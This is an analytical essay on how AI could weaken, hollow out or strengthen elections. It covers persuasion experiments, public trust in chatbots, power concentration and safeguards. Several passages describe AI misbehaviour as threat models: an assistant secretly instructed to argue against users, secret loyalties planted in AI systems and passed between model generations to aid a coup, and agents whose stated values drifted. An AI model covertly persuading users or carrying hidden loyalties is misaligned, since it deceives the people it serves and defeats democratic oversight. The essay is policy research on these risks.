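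People's views of presidential candidates are harder to change than their views on most policies. In experiments described by Vargiu and Nai, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Massachusetts, views of a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but voters outside an experiment might not.

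AI is also more persuasive than human experts. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points in text conversations. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, faster.

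*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. A short conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI mainly got people who already supported a cause to sign for it. A protest movement, or a ruling party that needed a large crowd, could use AI in this way to bring out its supporters.

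### Why the effect may be small outside the laboratory

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different groups. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

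| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the assistant had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the users with the secretly persuasive version had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but by the end only 60 per cent had seen a mention. If the other users were unaffected, the average effect on those who saw one was about 0.06 (0.034 divided by 0.6). That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a few passing remarks had little effect even on people who saw them.

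Rough figures show how much this matters for an election. Suppose 5 per cent of voters have one openly persuasive conversation, which moves them by 21 points, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until polling day:

0.05 × 21 × 0.4 = 0.42 percentage points

That could decide a very close election. It is also within the range of effects from ordinary political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one point. To move the result by 4 points, a campaign would need to have such conversations with almost half of all voters while its opponents did nothing in reply.

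Open persuasion is also easier to notice and resist. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a model is less convincing when people think it is politically biased. A company known to be using its chatbot for politics would therefore lose some of the influence it wanted.

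Velez and colleagues' finding is the best evidence against alarm, but it may not apply to confidence in elections. Their assistant had trouble raising a subject that few users cared about. After a disputed election, millions of people might ask a chatbot whether the vote was honest, so its owner would not need to steer the conversation to the subject. The answers could influence people nearly as much as an openly persuasive conversation does.

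Those answers might well strengthen belief. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20 per cent, an effect that could last two months. A chatbot might similarly use evidence to persuade a voter that an honest election had not been stolen, but a government could also use one to convince people that a stolen election had been honest. Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrats already pay for propaganda that makes them look competent, and AI would make it cheaper and able to keep responding to each person's doubts. The persuasion experiments mostly concern policies and candidates, so they do not show how much AI could change people's belief that votes were counted honestly.

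### Trusting a chatbot more than a representative

People might also lose interest in elections because they think AI would govern better. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can take part in decisions about AI, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. According to its *How the World Lives with AI*, 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives could. The latter share rose slightly over three rounds between March and August 2025, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. It does not seem to have kept rising, since it was 36.6 per cent in the ninth round.

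Few of these people want to hand power to AI. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Even assuming that AI would be more accurate than people, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The participants were online survey-takers, two-thirds of them under 35, and are probably more comfortable with AI than most people, which makes their reluctance to delegate more striking.

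Experiments and elections suggest that people accept AI more readily when it assists human decision-makers than when it replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting when it assisted human officials. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections.

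High trust in chatbots may therefore mostly reflect low trust in politicians. Nearly half of the project's ninth-round participants said that one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything, a belief they could have formed without using AI.

The more serious problem for the control of elections is who owns the chatbots. In the 2025 surveys, 55 per cent of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. A company could therefore have more influence through its chatbot than through statements in its own name. People who rely on a chatbot to explain a ballot measure still decide how to vote, but they may base that decision on arguments the company selected.

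### Separating AI from older causes

Confidence in democracy was low well before chatbots became popular. In the United States, satisfaction with it fell from 47 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2019. Americans' opinion of big business was also falling by then. Anyone who blames AI for today's figures has to show that confidence fell further than it would have without AI.

For job losses, the most promising method is to follow the same workers over time. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese 2025) combines 29 waves of a British election survey from 2017 to 2024 with monthly data on job vacancies to test whether workers in occupations exposed to AI lose faith in the fairness of the economy. Suppose the share who think hard work pays falls from 50 to 42 per cent in exposed occupations and from 50 to 47 per cent in others. This would suggest that AI caused the extra 5-point fall, but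 only if opinion in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2022, which researchers can check because the data start in 2017.

Testing the other mechanisms would require different comparisons. If a fake recording circulates in some districts and not in others, researchers could use surveys from before and after to see whether trust in the count fell only where people heard it. They could test persuasion directly by using Velez and colleagues' design with an assistant that argues about the honesty of elections. To find out whether reliance on AI reduces trust in representatives, they would have to check whether heavy users of chatbots lost trust after they began using them, since these users may have already lost it.

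Surveys would also have to ask about the institution itself, such as whether a candidate who loses should concede, or whether people would obey a president they had voted against. If people heavily exposed to AI became less willing to accept a defeat, while similar people without that exposure did not change, that would be good evidence that AI had damaged belief in elections. A fall in satisfaction would be much weaker evidence, because a change of government could reverse it within a year.

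## Institutions kept in form, abandoned or strengthened

Elections could stop mattering while surveys still showed that people believed in them. Voters would still choose a government and accept the result, but the government would no longer decide much. Something like this would follow from Premise 3, that elites will drop an institution that no longer serves them or strip it of power. But AI could also make elections harder for elites to evade, by letting citizens easily check what officials are doing.

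### Elections with little left to decide

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, described a possible American future in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will give people, and the most generous wins. Voters are getting richer and go along with it. A few people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. Asked whether democracy has to collapse in her worst scenarios, Hadshar answered, "in spirit, yes, although not necessarily in form".

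Elections in this scenario still have some effect. If one candidate offers every citizen 45,000 a year and the other offers 40,000, the result is worth 5,000 a year to each voter. But the result doesn't change who controls the army's AI, and those people could later stop the payments. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI. She worries that people living on payments would have nothing to withhold if a government began to abuse its power, whereas workers can strike.

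Hadshar thinks the change could come without a coup because AI makes it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants 100,000 people to carry out a political project today has to find, organise and persuade them, and some will refuse. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the system. Companies and governments with the best AI could then plan and negotiate far better than everyone else. She expects them to use this advantage mostly to make deals and turn the public against their opponents. In a mild version, a fairly broad set of organisations takes over the important decisions, while in an extreme one only a handful of people do.

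The least convincing step is that insiders would control nominations. Millions of Americans vote in party primaries, and in 2016 Donald Trump won the Republican nomination against the wishes of much of the party's leadership. Insiders could control nominations only if AI also swayed primary voters or discouraged unwelcome candidates from running. The companies would also have to want similar candidates, but in 2026 they were funding opposite sides.

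### How people could lose everything lawfully

The public can lose power without anyone breaking a law. Suppose a company legally replaces an accountant with AI. To pay her bills, she sells her shares and then her house at market price. An AI financial adviser persuades her to sign a contract that she would have refused on reflection, but she signs it freely. The AI industry lobbies against a tax that would have paid for her pension. If she sues, the court correctly finds that everyone acted within their rights.

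The same can happen on a much larger scale. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar mentions her colleague Tom Davidson's idea that one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company earned 1 per cent of world income and grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would earn half of world income after about 12 years and 99 per cent after about 24. No company of that size has ever grown so fast for so long, so the example depends on AI being very unlike earlier technologies.

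Even then, other people's combined income would have doubled during those 24 years. The company's lawful growth makes them poorer only if the company bids up the price of something scarce, such as land, or uses its wealth to change the law. Goldstein and Salib would add that a majority can vote to tax the company. So anyone who argues that people could lose everything lawfully needs to explain why voters would fail to protect themselves.

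*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how voters could ask the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of those profits on influencing both the state and the voters. If this worked, they would have more profit to spend on influence. Nobody has to plan this, because any company or government that holds back loses ground to others that do not. Strong property rights would not help by themselves, because the courts that protect a person's house also protect the company that buys it. People who had already sold what they owned would need new laws more than courts.

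### Why keep an election that changes nothing?

Powerless institutions can last a long time. Rome went on appointing consuls for more than five centuries after Augustus took most of their power. An elite that no longer needed elections might still keep them, if only because they cost little and abolishing them is risky.

Suppose an elite has wealth and power worth 1,000, and harmless elections cost it 0.5 a year. If it values next year's money at 0.95 times this year's, the cost of holding elections for ever is:

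0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10

Abolishing elections would save the elite 10. If it carried more than a 1 per cent chance of a revolt in which the elite lost everything, the expected loss would exceed the saving. The elite therefore does better to keep elections as long as ordinary people have some means of resisting. If AI made resistance hopeless, this reason for keeping them would disappear, but the saving would still be tiny.

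Rivalry within the elite may be a better protection, because it doesn't depend on the public being dangerous. If two AI companies and a president each hold part of the real power, each has to worry about who would rule if elections ended, and elections could spare them a fight, as Przeworski argued. They have this reason to keep elections only while none of them can defeat the others. Elections that mainly share out offices among rivals could also leave the public choosing among people who agree on everything that matters to the rivals.

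Habit can keep democratic institutions in place for a while. The interviewer suggested to Hadshar that people who had fought for decades to win the vote would be outraged to lose it, and Hadshar agreed that she didn't expect countries like the United States to take it away. They also discussed the writer Anton Leicht's idea that the value people place on everyone having a say might survive the first years of automation and then fade. A ruler who had grown up in a country where nobody worked might see no reason to consult people who contributed nothing. Hadshar thinks AI could make values change faster and less predictably, since it would produce more of what people read. Today's democracies give the vote to retired and unemployed people, which suggests that they value it for reasons other than economic usefulness. But those people have working relatives, and most of them have worked or expect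 to, so their position differs from that of people in a country where nobody works.

Foreign opinion gives an elite a reason to keep elections only if the elite needs something from foreigners. Sanctions did not remove Lukashenko, though he later made concessions to have some of them lifted. A country that could produce almost everything it wanted with AI would care less about sanctions. If most powerful countries had stopped holding meaningful elections, few governments would be left to impose sanctions.

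### Control of superintelligence

Some people who worry about AI argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so that balance would be gone.

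Suppose a government agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project refuses to hand it over. The president orders the army to seize the data centres, but the AI defeats the army. Congress passes a law, but the head of the project ignores it. After that, the country has elections only if this person allows them. By this reasoning, it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the superintelligence first, because in both cases one person or a small group would have unlimited power.

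People who make the argument usually allow for two exceptions. AI might improve slowly and spread widely, so that nobody gets far enough ahead. Or the AI itself might protect democracy by refusing any order to violate people's rights. A legislature could require companies to train their models to refuse such orders and to let auditors inspect the training, but it would have to act before anyone was strong enough to ignore it. The requirement could also make today's form of government permanent, when people might later have found a better one.

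The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and neither its generals nor its scientists used them to take over. This precedent is somewhat reassuring about superintelligence, but nuclear weapons can't police a population or collect taxes. Building and delivering them also took thousands of people, who would have had to support a takeover. The argument about superintelligence depends on the assumption that its controller would need almost no one's help.

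The size of the lead is a better point to question. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another. How much a few months' lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If the amount of work a company's AI can do doubles every year, a company three months ahead can do about 19 per cent more than its rival. If it doubles every month because AI is improving AI, the same lead lets the company do eight times as much. Cotra therefore thinks the situation would be especially precarious if progress sped up in this way, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

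A takeover might not require overwhelming power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways in which AI could help a small group seize a state:

- A head of government could have the state's AI workers trained to be loyal to that leader personally. If they replaced the officials and soldiers who would have objected, the leader could cancel an election and still have a working government.
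- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. In Hadshar's example, a chief executive has each generation of AI pass this loyalty on to the next, and the company then sells its systems to the government and the army.
- A few people could have sole use of the abilities that make a coup possible, such as planning or hacking.

The army would not have to be fully automated. Hadshar points out that very small forces have sometimes taken over countries because everyone else believed they had already won. Each officer gives way because he expects the others to, which is the coordination problem again. A few automated units and control of the news might therefore be enough to take over a country.

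Armies are slow to buy new equipment, which could give opponents time to notice. But Hadshar fears that armies will adopt AI slowly and then, under pressure from a rival, very quickly, without having learned how to vet it. If one company were far ahead in AI, its own systems might be the only ones able to inspect its products.

A person with unlimited power would not necessarily abolish elections openly. Someone whom no vote could remove would gain almost nothing by it, for the same reason that the elite with 1,000 would save only 10. Open abolition is most tempting to a ruler who has enough loyal force to survive the reaction but could still lose office at the next election, so it would be a sign that elections had still been able to remove the ruler.

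### Forethought's estimates

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article from Forethought's newsletter, the writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 60 per cent chance that both happen, the chance of reaching this outcome in this way would be 0.6 × 23, or about 14 per cent.

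Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company total about 8 per cent. They are less likely, in nonplus's view, mainly because a government can see a company on its territory becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

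These numbers are personal judgements with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions more consistent, but it adds no evidence about the world. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the figures, because others can examine the reason for it, which is that a company has to get past a government with an army and a president working with the company does not.

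In the ranking, only the partnership between an elected leader and a company closely resembles what premise 3 describes, in which people gain power through elections and markets and then free themselves from both. If an autocracy won the race, its rulers would never have depended on free elections, and public belief in elections in other countries would not have protected anyone.

The estimate covers both abolished elections and powerless ones, because 25 people could control the future in either case. It leaves out Hadshar's milder scenario, in which a broad set of organisations makes the decisions. The chance that elections lose most of their importance could therefore be well above 23 per cent, even if every number in the article is correct.

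### AI that helps citizens check officials

The same technology could make officials easier to control. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so it helps people who knew less before. A voter could have an AI agent check whether the evidence supports a minister's claim and whether the minister said the opposite two years ago. These checks now take time and expertise. If many voters used agents this way, politicians would have less reason to use bad arguments.

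The political economist Andy Hall goes further in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He wants AI to inform voters and governments better and to act as each citizen's delegate, under rules that stop AI companies from dominating everyone else. A delegate could follow council and school board meetings, tell its user about decisions that affect them, claim benefits they had never applied for, submit comments on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote.

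This would weaken one of the main advantages of small groups. Stigler's air passengers had hardly any reason to study airline licensing. If an AI agent can follow it for pennies, a passenger can learn which legislators voted for a rule that raises her fares. She still has little reason to act alone, but her agent could find 100,000 other passengers with the same complaint and file their objections together. The airlines would have agents too, so the gain to passengers depends on AI giving the most help to people who previously did nothing.

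Hall cites older evidence that information changes how representatives behave. In a study of American newspapers, Snyder and Stromberg found that where coverage was more intensive, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less by party, and legislators worked harder. Newspaper readers also know that their neighbours have seen the same story, which helps them to act together. But people who get private answers from a chatbot do not know what others have seen, so millions could each learn of a scandal and assume that nobody else cared.

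Hall and his colleagues have tried out several parts of the idea, with mixed results:

- **Advice to voters.** In Japan, AI models recommended that left-wing voters support the Japanese Communist Party. The apparent reason was that the models could read a great deal on the party's website and very little from established newspapers or other parties.
- **Shareholder votes.** An AI's recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to the wording of a proposal could reverse them.
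- **Loyalty over time.** Agents that had to do repetitive, grinding work were more likely to start talking like aggrieved Marxists. Hall doesn't think they were conscious or rebelling, but a delegate whose stated values change with its workload is a poor representative.
- **Self-government.** Hall gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done.

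Hall regards these as design problems, which seems right for the Japanese one because better access to newspapers should help. The shareholder result is more worrying for politics. Drafters of a ballot measure could test thousands of wordings on the most popular AI model and pick the one it recommends, and a single weakness would then affect every voter who relied on that model. JPMorgan is already building an AI system to help it vote on $7 trillion of its clients' assets. None of these trials measured the effect that would matter most, which is whether any elected official behaved differently.

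Better engineering won't settle who owns the agents. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her agent to file a complaint against the company that makes it. The company can change the agent's behaviour at any time, and it also writes, interprets and enforces the published principles that its models are supposed to follow. Page's darker scenario, which somewhat resembles George Orwell's *1984*, raises the related problem of surveillance. The screens in the novel monitor their viewers, and an agent with information about which officials a citizen distrusts would be very useful to those officials.

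Hall wants companies to share power with outsiders, and suggests that they could promise to accept outside review if their competitors do the same. Suppose accepting review that can halt a product costs a company 10 in lost sales if it accepts alone and 2 if its rivals also accept. A company that thinks review is worth 5 would refuse to go first but would sign a conditional promise. Hall admits that companies have weak incentives to limit themselves, and that pressure from governments, customers and the public is not yet strong enough. A company that expected to win the race soon would have the least reason to sign.

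### Telling the outcomes apart

An observer could look for different signs of each outcome.

| What to check | Elections without effect | Elections in danger of abolition | Elections that bind more tightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow change of government | Payments to citizens change, but control of AI and the army does not | The loser delays the handover or cancels the next vote | Both change |
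| Whom the army's AI must obey | Officials whom no election can replace | The leader personally | The law, as courts interpret it |
| A public order that would cost an AI company a lot | Nobody can issue one | The company obeys if the leader wants it to | The company obeys, or wins in court |

Researchers can test the effect of a change of government by comparing places where a party barely won with places where it barely lost, because these places should be similar in most other ways. Suppose one party promises a 40 per cent tax on AI profits and the other promises 20 per cent. Two years after close elections, the tax averages 37 per cent in states where the first party won and 23 per cent in states where the second won, so the election result moved the tax by 14 points. If close elections ten years later moved it by only 1 point, with the same promises, elections would still be held but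 would have almost no effect on this tax.

The test has to cover each subject separately. In Hadshar's scenario, elections would still change the size of people's payments, so an average over all policies might suggest that elections still work. The average would also miss cases where companies had approved both candidates in advance, because both would promise the same tax. Two parties may agree because most voters do, so the most revealing subjects are those on which polls show that voters clearly disagree with the AI companies.

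A recent agreement shows how hard such signs can be to interpret. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority will receive reports or be able to impose sanctions. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. This is consistent with a world in which nobody can give an AI company a costly order, but an elected president also signed the document, and Congress or the next president could replace it with a law. If a government that had campaigned on regulating AI took office and left the arrangement alone, that would be much stronger evidence that elections had lost their effect.

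### Safeguards and the premises they attack

Spreading the ownership of AI would weaken premise 4, because elites would again need something that the public could withhold. But owning shares need not bring control, as at Anthropic. Letting many people run capable AI themselves would give them more real power, though it would also help anyone who wanted to cause harm. Spreading ownership would rely mainly on tax and competition law, which depend on legislatures that still have power.

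Giving several branches of government access to the best AI more directly targets premise 3, because it would make elections and courts harder to strip of their power. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, quotes her as doubting that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. A court that takes a year to rule on an order cannot restrain an executive whose AI issues a thousand orders a day. *Liberty by Design*, a book on keeping government free in an age of AI, argues for this reason that new laws are necessary but not enough, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their own oversight while people stay in charge.

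This works only if the branches don't all depend on the same supplier. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that any company's AI has a secret loyalty. If the executive, the legislature and the courts all buy from one company, there is a 5 per cent chance that all three have AI with the same secret loyalty. If they buy from three companies whose risks are independent, the chance that all three systems are disloyal is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. The real risks would not be fully independent because companies are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, as Cotra notes. Using several suppliers would also give more companies a chance to plant a disloyal system in one branch, so each branch would still need to inspect what it bought.

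Limits on automated force target the part of premise 4 about soldiers and police. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests barring military AI from attacking civilians and requiring several independent authorisations for extreme actions. The second rule would restore some of the protection people had when rulers depended on willing officers. If five people had to agree before an automated force could act, and each had a 50 per cent chance of refusing an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, the order would go through about 3 per cent of the time. If the president could replace anyone who refused, it would soon go through every time. The rule therefore needs authorisers whom the president can't replace, and software that won't act without their approval.

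Governments will find this rule the hardest to accept. Cotra expects every country's military to come to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and a general who must get five signatures before acting may lose to an opponent who can act immediately. A government could reduce this conflict between the rule and the need for speed by treating foreign and domestic uses of force differently. Defence against a foreign missile may have to be automatic, but a government rarely has a military reason to hurry an attack on its own citizens.
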